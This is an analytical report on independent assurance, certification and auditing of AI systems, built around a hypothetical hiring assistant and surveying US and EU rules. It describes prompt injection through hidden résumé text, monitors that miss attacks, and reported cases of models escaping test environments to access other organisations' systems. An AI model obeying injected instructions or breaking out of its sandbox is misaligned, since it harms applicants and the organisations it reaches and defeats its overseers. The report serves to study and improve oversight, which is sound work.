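An accreditation body needs a standard against which to judge an assessor's work. If experts don't agree on how to test a model, accreditation may only show that an assessor carries out a poor test consistently. Accreditation can also make a method harder to replace, because firms that have paid to be accredited for it will want to keep using it. *Mind the Gap* says that some assurance methods are workable for narrow uses of AI but that assurance of systems based on large language models is at a very early stage.

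The public may also read too much into an official mark. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before going on the market.

But accreditation covers stated activities, so it can begin before every method is settled. UKAS could accredit a firm to calculate selection rates for hiring tools without implying that the firm could examine a frontier model. An accreditor could also check some of the skills now, such as protecting confidential data, drawing a sample and recording evidence, because they are much older than AI. Waiting has a downside too, because companies are already hiring assessors.

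Accreditors could find out which activities are ready for accreditation by giving several assessors the same system and comparing their answers, as they already do with testing laboratories. If ten firms measured the bias of one résumé screener and got nearly the same figure, accreditation for that test would be meaningful, provided the test measured the right thing. If they examined the same frontier model and half of them missed a dangerous ability that had been confirmed by other means, it would be too early to accredit anyone for that work, but the accreditor would know which firms' methods to study.

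## What each kind of report can certify

A competent, independent assessor can still mislead people if its report seems to promise more than the work supports. Suppose a company called Larkhill sells employers a hiring assistant that reads and scores applications, answers applicants' questions and books interviews. Larkhill built it on a general-purpose model licensed from a frontier developer, added its own instructions and filters, and connected it to employers' calendars and applicant records.

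Larkhill commissions six outside assessments, and all of them go well. The table gives the strongest truthful sentence each report might contain, a claim readers tend to infer from it, and why that claim doesn't follow.

| Report | Strongest truthful sentence | What readers tend to infer | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared 200 scores behind Larkhill's published bias figures with its database, and 198 matched." | The bias figures are right | The assessor gave no opinion, and the database itself could be wrong |
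| Bias-audit summary | "Among 12,000 applicants in 2025, no reported group's selection rate was below 84% of the highest group's." | The assistant doesn't discriminate | The summary leaves out age and disability, and pooled data can hide bias at one employer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | "Larkhill's management system for developing its hiring assistant conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." | ISO has approved the assistant | ISO doesn't issue certificates, and the certifier examined procedures, not the assistant's decisions |
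| SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 certificate | "Larkhill's security controls met the SOC 2 criteria from January to June, and version 4.2 of the assistant met AIUC-1 in September." | Nobody can hack the assistant or make it leak data | Both rest on samples, and attackers can try things the testers didn't |
| Process-and-outcome assurance | "We had adequate access, and version 4.2 met the framework's best-practice criteria at every stage." | Larkhill's good process guarantees good decisions, including in the next version | No one has shown that high grades predict good results, and the next version may differ |
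| Short evaluation of the underlying model | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." | Products built on the model are safe | The evaluators didn't test hiring decisions or Larkhill's instructions, filters and tools |

All six sentences could be true even if the assistant treated older applicants badly. Suppose it gives lower scores to people who left university more than 25 years ago. The bias audit doesn't cover age. The ISO certifier might have confirmed that Larkhill ran an age test before every release, without noticing that the test included too few older people to reveal the problem. The SOC 2 accountants checked who could log in to Larkhill's servers, the AIUC-1 testers might not have tried résumés that would reveal the problem, and the model's evaluators never tested it on résumés. The process-and-outcome assessor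 had the best chance of catching it, because they ask which groups the developers compared.

The sentences also differ in how easily someone else could check them. Another firm could repeat the comparison of 200 scores in an afternoon and would probably get the same answer, but a reader would learn little about the assistant from it. The process-and-outcome sentence covers far more but depends much more on the assessor's judgement. A buyer who wants a broad conclusion usually has to rely more on that judgement.

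Larkhill also depends on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Auditing only the model isn't enough either, since a model that is safe on its own may not be safe once Larkhill connects it to applicants' records.

Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks lie outside the scope. Larkhill could encourage this mistake without writing anything false, for example by putting six logos on its website under the heading "Independently assessed".

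### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

A SOC 2 report gives a licensed accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The accountant always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. At Larkhill, the accountant might pick 25 people who left during that period and check that someone closed their accounts.

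The AICPA, the US accountants' institute, owns the SOC 2 criteria. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on changing them, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). If the changes take effect, a buyer comparing two SOC 2 reports would need to know which version of the criteria each accountant used.

An employer wouldn't normally learn from a SOC 2 report whether an applicant could manipulate the assistant. For example, the applicant might use hidden white text in a résumé to instruct the assistant to rank it first. This attack, called prompt injection, can work even if every password and server at Larkhill is secure.

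AIUC-1 covers risks of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six domains, which Sigman (2026) describes in *What is AIUC-1?*:

- Data and privacy, including leaks and unauthorised use of customers' data for training.
- Security, including prompt injection and other attacks.
- Safety, including harmful outputs.
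- Reliability, including invented facts and tool calls that nobody authorised.
- Accountability, including who approves changes and what happens when the agent fails.
- Society, including use of the agent for cyberattacks.

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and helps the company fill any gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or misuses its tools. An accredited audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. The company then has a full audit every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

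In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification together. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they called the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The two fit together well because the accountant can check that Larkhill restricts its staff's access to applicants' records, while AIUC tests whether a stranger can prompt the assistant to reveal them.

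"Comprehensive" is harder to justify, because the company being assessed largely sets the scope. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Larkhill could therefore have the part of its assistant that books interviews certified and leave out the part that scores applicants. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, so an employer should ask what the testers did.

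The word "independent" also needs some qualification. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps clients close gaps before it tests them, which creates a self-review threat. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because they would lose money if a certified agent caused an insured loss. That incentive is real, but it doesn't extend to harms the policy excludes. Sigman and Desai work for Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, so they also have an interest in the standard's success.

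Some descriptions of the certificate go beyond what a tester can establish. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes it as showing that an organisation "takes AI governance seriously". An assessor can find out whether Larkhill has controls and whether they withstand certain attacks, but not how seriously Larkhill takes AI governance. Larkhill might have applied for the certificate only because a large customer insisted.

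KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, was more careful about its own certificate. In August 2026, it announced that aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff by voice to record their expertise, had received AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG's US firm, told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

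### Why "safe" needs criteria

Suppose Larkhill asks an assessor to certify that its assistant is safe. An applicant might take "safe" to mean that the assistant won't reject her because of her age. An employer's head of security might take it to mean that hidden text in a résumé won't manipulate the assistant, and the frontier developer might take it to mean that nobody can use the model to plan an attack. The assistant could be safe in one of these senses but not the others. The aims can also conflict, because a filter strict enough to catch every hidden instruction might also reject honest résumés with unusual formatting.

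Even with one agreed meaning, the criterion must state how many failures are acceptable. Suppose the assessor hides instructions in 10,000 résumés and the assistant obeys 12 of them, a rate of 0.12%. The assistant passes if the criterion allows one failure in 500, but fails if it allows only one in 1,000. Two assessors could therefore agree on every detail of the test and still disagree about whether the assistant is safe. More testing can't settle which limit is right, because that depends on how much harm a failure does, who suffers it and what it would cost to prevent.

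Someone therefore has to choose the limit, and the report should say who did, which might be a legislature, a standards body, a customer or Larkhill itself. Brundage and colleagues say there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. They suggest drawing on regulations, international standards, good industry practice and companies' own commitments. Companies' commitments are the easiest to find, but meeting them shows only that the company kept its own promises, which may have been modest.

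Once someone has set the limit, the assessor can report, for example, "The assistant obeyed hidden instructions in fewer than one in 500 of our test résumés." This finding is much less reassuring than "The assistant is safe", but a reader can check it, compare it with a rival's result and argue that the limit should be stricter.

If "safe" means that the assistant will never fail, no assessor can certify it from tests, however many they run.

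### What a clean test result leaves possible

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the assistant reveals one applicant's details to another in any given conversation. If an assessor runs *n* independent test conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

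(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) uses the example of 30 items tested without a failure, where the upper bound is 3/30, or 10%, at 95% confidence.

If Larkhill's assistant completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses by employers and applicants would still produce 10,000 failures.

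If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests would have been less than 5%. The 0.1% is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower or even zero. Decision Science News quotes a statistician's complaint that the range can be very broad.

Ruling out lower failure rates quickly becomes expensive. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and each test costs money to run and score. Kim, Gu and colleagues (not the group that designed the Carnegie Mellon framework) point out that over a million queries, 99.9% reliability means 1,000 failures and 99.999% means ten.

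Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. If the assistant's true failure rate were 0.05%, half the bound, it would have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. An assessor who expects a few failures can run more tests and set a limit that allows for them.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply this kind of reasoning to claims that a model can't do something dangerous. The evaluator sets a threshold rate, runs *n* independent trials, counts the model's *k* successes, and asks whether the result justifies concluding that the true success rate is below the threshold. They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters.

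The right threshold depends on who uses the model. A 0.1% failure rate might be tolerable when the assistant books interviews, since most people will notice a wrong date. But an attacker who can retry, with a 0.1% chance of success each time, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### How the arithmetic can mislead

The tests must resemble real use. Suppose Larkhill's 3,000 tests all use résumés in English, but 5% of real applicants write in another language, and the assistant mishandles 10% of their applications. The overall failure rate would be 0.5%, five times the supposed upper bound, and ten million uses would produce 50,000 failures. More tests in English wouldn't reveal the problem.

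The tests must also be independent. An assessor might write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times to get 3,000 tests. If the assistant responds the same way to every version of a question, the 3,000 tests count as only about 100, and the bound is about 3%.

The bound also depends on how many leaks the scoring software detects. If it detects only half, finding none in 3,000 tests gives an upper bound on the leak rate of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

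Finally, a reader needs to know how many times the assessor ran the whole set of tests. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of a clean run. If, after each bad run, Larkhill makes a change that has no effect and tries again, it has about a 64% chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts. A report that mentions only the last run would be accurate but very misleading.

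The number of tests behind KPMG's certificate reveals little by itself. If all 900 tests had looked for the same failure and none had found it, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.33%. But the tests covered several kinds of failure, including invented facts, unsafe content and prompt injection. If the testers had divided them equally among six kinds, each would have had 150 tests and an upper bound of 2%. Finding no critical or major vulnerabilities also doesn't rule out less serious failures. And because many of the tests were deliberate attacks, even a precise failure rate wouldn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

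### When a conclusion expires

Larkhill's test results could become outdated through configuration drift if the frontier developer replaced the underlying model, or if Larkhill connected the assistant to a payroll system or relaxed a filter.

The six reports go out of date at different rates. The finding that 198 of 200 scores matched will always be true, though it may stop being useful. The SOC 2 opinion covers only January to June. New York City's law lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year from the date of the audit, regardless of when the tool last changed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reasonably remain valid when Larkhill adopts a new model, because it covers the company's procedures for managing such changes. The evaluation of the underlying model may go out of date soonest, because Larkhill may no longer use the version it covers.

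AIUC's quarterly tests shorten the gap but don't close it. If Larkhill updated its assistant every two weeks, it would release six or seven versions a quarter, and AIUC would test one. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the most recent retest.

Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates should lapse or drop to a lower grade automatically when the facts behind them change. The assessor would list the conditions the conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and define which changes are significant. The company would warn the assessor about planned changes, and software would monitor for others. After a significant change, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower grade until someone reviewed it.

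Brundage and colleagues suggest that the assessor examine governance and safety culture only once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour and settings. They cite aviation as a precedent, where an organisation must have its certificate amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

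But AI systems change much more often than airlines do, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification. A company that updated its product weekly would almost never have a valid certificate if every change required recertification, and it might delay a security fix to avoid losing its certificate. If the company instead decided which changes required recertification, it could call nearly all of them minor.

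One compromise would be to agree in advance which changes suspend Larkhill's certificate. A new underlying model, a new tool or a weaker filter could suspend it immediately. After smaller changes, such as rewording the assistant's instructions, software could rerun a fixed set of tests and suspend the certificate only if the results worsened by more than an agreed amount. Larkhill would also need a contract requiring the frontier developer to report changes to the model, because otherwise Larkhill could lose the basis for its certificate without knowing.

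An expiry date is only useful if people find out that the certificate has lapsed. Larkhill's customers might still have a PDF from the spring in their files. For frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, updated as changes happen. Two of the paper's many authors work at AIUC, which would probably gain from more frequent retesting, but the case for expiry dates doesn't depend on who does the tests.

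### The expectation gap

A clean financial audit gives only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The auditor must consider the risk of fraud, but forged documents or colluding managers can fool even a careful auditor. Many people nonetheless believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud. The difference between what the public believes and what the auditor undertakes is called the expectation gap. Brundage and colleagues describe it as persistent, even after the reforms that followed Enron.

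The gap between what people think a report certifies and what it actually certifies could easily be wider for AI than for financial audits. Most investors know roughly what financial accounts are for, but a job applicant who sees that a hiring assistant is "certified" may not know whether the certificate covers bias, security or documentation. AI certificates are also newer, and several have names that don't indicate what they cover.

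Better wording can correct only part of the problem. If readers expect a guarantee that nobody could give, the assessor can explain what the work covered. But sometimes auditors fail to do what the public reasonably expects, as when US inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions. Those auditors need to do better work, since more disclaimers would protect only them.

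### What a report must state

To narrow the gap, a report has to make the limits of its conclusion clear. It needs at least the six items in the table, which compares vague statements about Larkhill's assistant with more useful ones.

| Item | Vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Larkhill's AI agent" | "Version 4.2 of the hiring assistant, running on the developer's March model, with access to calendars and applicant records" |
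| Exclusions | "Some matters were out of scope" | "We did not test for age bias, because Larkhill holds no data on applicants' ages" |
| Criteria | "Industry best practice" | "The assistant should obey hidden instructions in no more than one in 500 test résumés, a limit that Larkhill chose" |
| Access | "Larkhill cooperated fully" | "We ran the assistant ourselves and interviewed six staff, but Larkhill did not give us its incident records" |
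| Level of confidence | "Robust assurance" | "Limited assurance: we relied mainly on Larkhill's own test results and repeated 5% of them" |
| Date | "2026" | "We finished testing on 14 November 2026, and this conclusion lapses if the model, tools or filters change" |

Larkhill would sometimes lose a sale because of the useful column, since an employer who reads that no one tested for age bias may ask for that test before buying. This is a good reason for the assessor, rather than the company, to write the summary that customers see.

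The report needs to give reasons for its exclusions because the same gap can have very different causes. Brundage and colleagues give lack of resources, irrelevance and denial of access as examples. A reader would worry much more about the missing incident records if Larkhill had refused to provide them than if it had been in business for only a month and had none.

They also want the report to give the reasoning behind each conclusion and the auditor's reservations, if any. Outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, senior managers and sometimes regulators would get the full report. Desai adds that executives choosing a supplier need to know who did the assessment and whether they had the right expertise. Assessors should also explain their methods and disclose relevant commercial relationships.

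For a numerical result, the report should give the number of tests, failures and earlier runs, and explain how the assessor chose the test cases. A finding of no leaks could come from 30 tests or 300,000, and the upper bound on the leak rate would be 10% in the first case and 0.001% in the second.

Most applicants and many employers will never see the report, only a badge or a line in a sales brochure. The assessor's contract can allow Larkhill to quote the conclusion only if it also gives the scope, the main exclusions and the date. Larkhill's website would then have to include a statement short enough to fit under a logo, such as "Tested for prompt injection in November 2026; not tested for age bias".

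## What laws and pledges require, and what follows a bad finding

A company like Larkhill can decide for itself whether to commission an outside assessment and what to do about the result. Other companies have promised to have assessments, or must have them by law. As of December 2026, the four most important sets of rules are a White House accord with six AI companies, an Illinois law on frontier developers, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

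| Question | White House accord | Illinois law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an assessment? | The six companies that signed | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring, or in some regulated products | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company | The company | Many providers assess themselves; others choose a notified body | The company |
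| What is in scope? | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Whether the company complied with the law and its own safety framework | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | The model's systemic risks |
| What does independence mean? | No definition | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors | Evaluators must be external and independent |
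| Who sees the report? | A committee of the company's board | The public and the state see a redacted version | Mainly the provider, the notified body and, on request, the authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| What can follow a bad finding? | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | The state can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | A notified body can refuse a certificate, and authorities can order a product off the market | The European Commission can demand changes and ultimately restrict the model |

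New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act also let the company choose its assessor.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the accord covers only machines cleverer than people.

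Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
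3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the external assessor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

In the third layer, an assessor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended, and does not assess its models. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other computers, and it does catch half. The assessor could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended, even though the other half of the attempts got through.

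Desai adds that the accord leaves open who is qualified to carry out assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But they name only the board committee as a recipient of the assessor's findings. Unless a company publishes more, its customers will have to rely on its announcements.

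Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that ignored it might be embarrassed but not penalized. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

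The commitments at first had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the deadlines Stan lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

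The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards they would be audited against. An auditor could spend January commenting on the drafts, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped to shape, which is a self-review threat.

The December statement also seems to describe a different job from the one in the accord, under which the assessor checks whether controls work. The White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work on the models themselves. An auditor could do one job without the other, so the contracts will matter more than the public wording.

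Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can set up a voluntary scheme faster than Congress can pass a law. Its value will depend on how much the companies publish and what they ask the auditors to do.

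### The Illinois audit requirement

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety practices of large frontier developers. Of these, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The three states that passed measures on third-party audits in 2026 are Illinois, California and Virginia, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such measures and advised legislators on some of them. The California and Virginia measures concern the assessors and don't require developers to be audited.

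Illinois's governor signed the state's law in July 2026, after the lower house passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold. Computing is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect substitute because a developer that found a way to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing could escape the audit.

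The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models, how it manages the risks of using models internally, and how it uses third parties to assess risk.

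The developer decides what to promise on each topic and must then keep those promises. If it promised to test before release whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, but skipped one model, the auditor should report a deviation. If it promised only to "consider appropriate testing", the auditor might find nothing wrong. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer may prefer vague promises. Publication discourages vagueness somewhat, because critics can compare companies' frameworks.

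The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the law doesn't define "financial interest". It is therefore unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer advice would qualify. The law also doesn't require the developer to change auditors periodically. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, which would let an accounting firm qualify by hiring specialists. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI.

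The access rules are stronger. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies, or may restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets but could make it hard for an auditor to keep the evidence behind its conclusion. The law also doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model itself.

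In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. These disclosures give readers much of what they need to judge the conclusion, but the law doesn't require the auditor to state a level of assurance.

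Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted version. The law doesn't assign anyone to check whether the redactions were justified. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

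A critical report doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. For the largest developers, bad publicity or the loss of a cautious customer would probably cost more.

The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028.

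### Licensing the assessors

Some legislators and campaigners want governments to license private "independent verification organisations", or IVOs, to check AI developers. The state would set requirements for the IVOs and oversee them, and the IVOs would do the technical work. Supporters hope that specialist organisations can hire experts and update their methods faster than a government agency. But developers who can choose among several IVOs may choose a lenient one. Licensing helps only if the state revokes the licences of IVOs that do bad work, and the state would need technical staff to recognise bad work.

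The Transparency Coalition describes early steps towards such a system in California and Virginia. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. The state's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

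A register can show buyers which assessors are in the market, and the state can remove assessors from it, but registration doesn't prove that they are competent. California's ban on unregistered auditors also gives the disagreement over terminology legal consequences. An unregistered firm might call a bias test an "evaluation" instead of an "audit" to avoid the ban, and whether that worked would depend on how the law defined "audit".

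### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The maker of a résumé screener would check its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. The Act doesn't require an outsider to test the software for bias, though a job applicant who saw the mark might assume that one had.

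Systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other biometric data are the main exception on the list. Their provider can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards the Commission has recognised for the purpose. The provider must use a notified body if those standards don't exist or it has applied only part of them. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device generally follows that product's assessment rules, which often involve a notified body too.

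A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the system's documentation. It can examine the training and test data and run its own tests if it is dissatisfied with the provider's. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider can't lawfully put the system on the EU market by that route. None of the other regimes in the table gives an outside assessor that much power.

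The EU's legislators limited the use of notified bodies partly because product certifiers had little experience with AI. The Commission can later require assessment by a notified body for more uses. For now, a hiring tool could affect millions of applicants without any outside assessment under the Act, though national authorities can still investigate it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

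Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the harmonised standards were late. The rules would then apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the code of practice sets out one way of doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta, which has joined the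 White House accord, refused to sign the code.

Signatories agree to test their models for systemic risk internally and to have qualified, independent external evaluators test them too. A signatory doesn't need the external evaluation if it can show that the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The second exception is understandable in a field with few experts, but a company that offers evaluators unattractive terms could fail to find one and then rely on its own tests.

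The signatory sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes any reports from external evaluators or explains why there are none. The public may see only a summary. A regulator therefore gets more information under the code than in Illinois, and the public gets less.

Under the code, the developer has to decide whether a risk is acceptable by criteria it set in advance, so a bad evaluation doesn't automatically block a release. But the Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

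### Whether a finding should be able to stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal rules. The evaluator can't block a release under OpenAI's 2026 proposal, but the government could under Anthropic's.

The argument for a power to block releases is that fines come too late for some harms. If a developer releases a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a fine the following year won't undo an attack. The developer also has a strong incentive to release the model if it has spent heavily on it and a rival is about to release a similar one. OpenAI's approach would leave the final decision to a company in that position.

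The argument against automatic consequences is that they make a test's errors matter more. Suppose that one new model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so about 84% of the flagged models would be safe. A government that blocked every flagged model would delay many useful products, but one that ignored the flags would let through 18 dangerous models that the test had caught. It would make more sense to delay a flagged model briefly while a second team repeats the tests.

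A power to block would also change how companies treat assessors. A developer that can ignore a finding loses little by giving an evaluator generous access, but it might contest every request for access if the finding could delay its most important product. This is a reason to combine a power to block with a legal right of access.

Government testers would need independence too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that could influence the tests might go easy on a company it liked or delay a product from one it disliked. Publishing the criteria in advance and letting developers appeal to a court would reduce that risk.

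The release controls in both proposals leave some risks uncovered. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing, according to Mascellino. A rule about releases wouldn't have prevented these incidents. Illinois covers a little of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

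OpenAI has also endorsed basing a national standard on the approach shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, and calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois auditors can't block a release either, so on this point the Illinois law is closer to OpenAI's position than to Anthropic's.

### Whether companies act on findings

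The largest study of this question is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. One of its four authors, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is not enough. The study covers 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

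A minority of the findings were warnings that called for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

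They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%). They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

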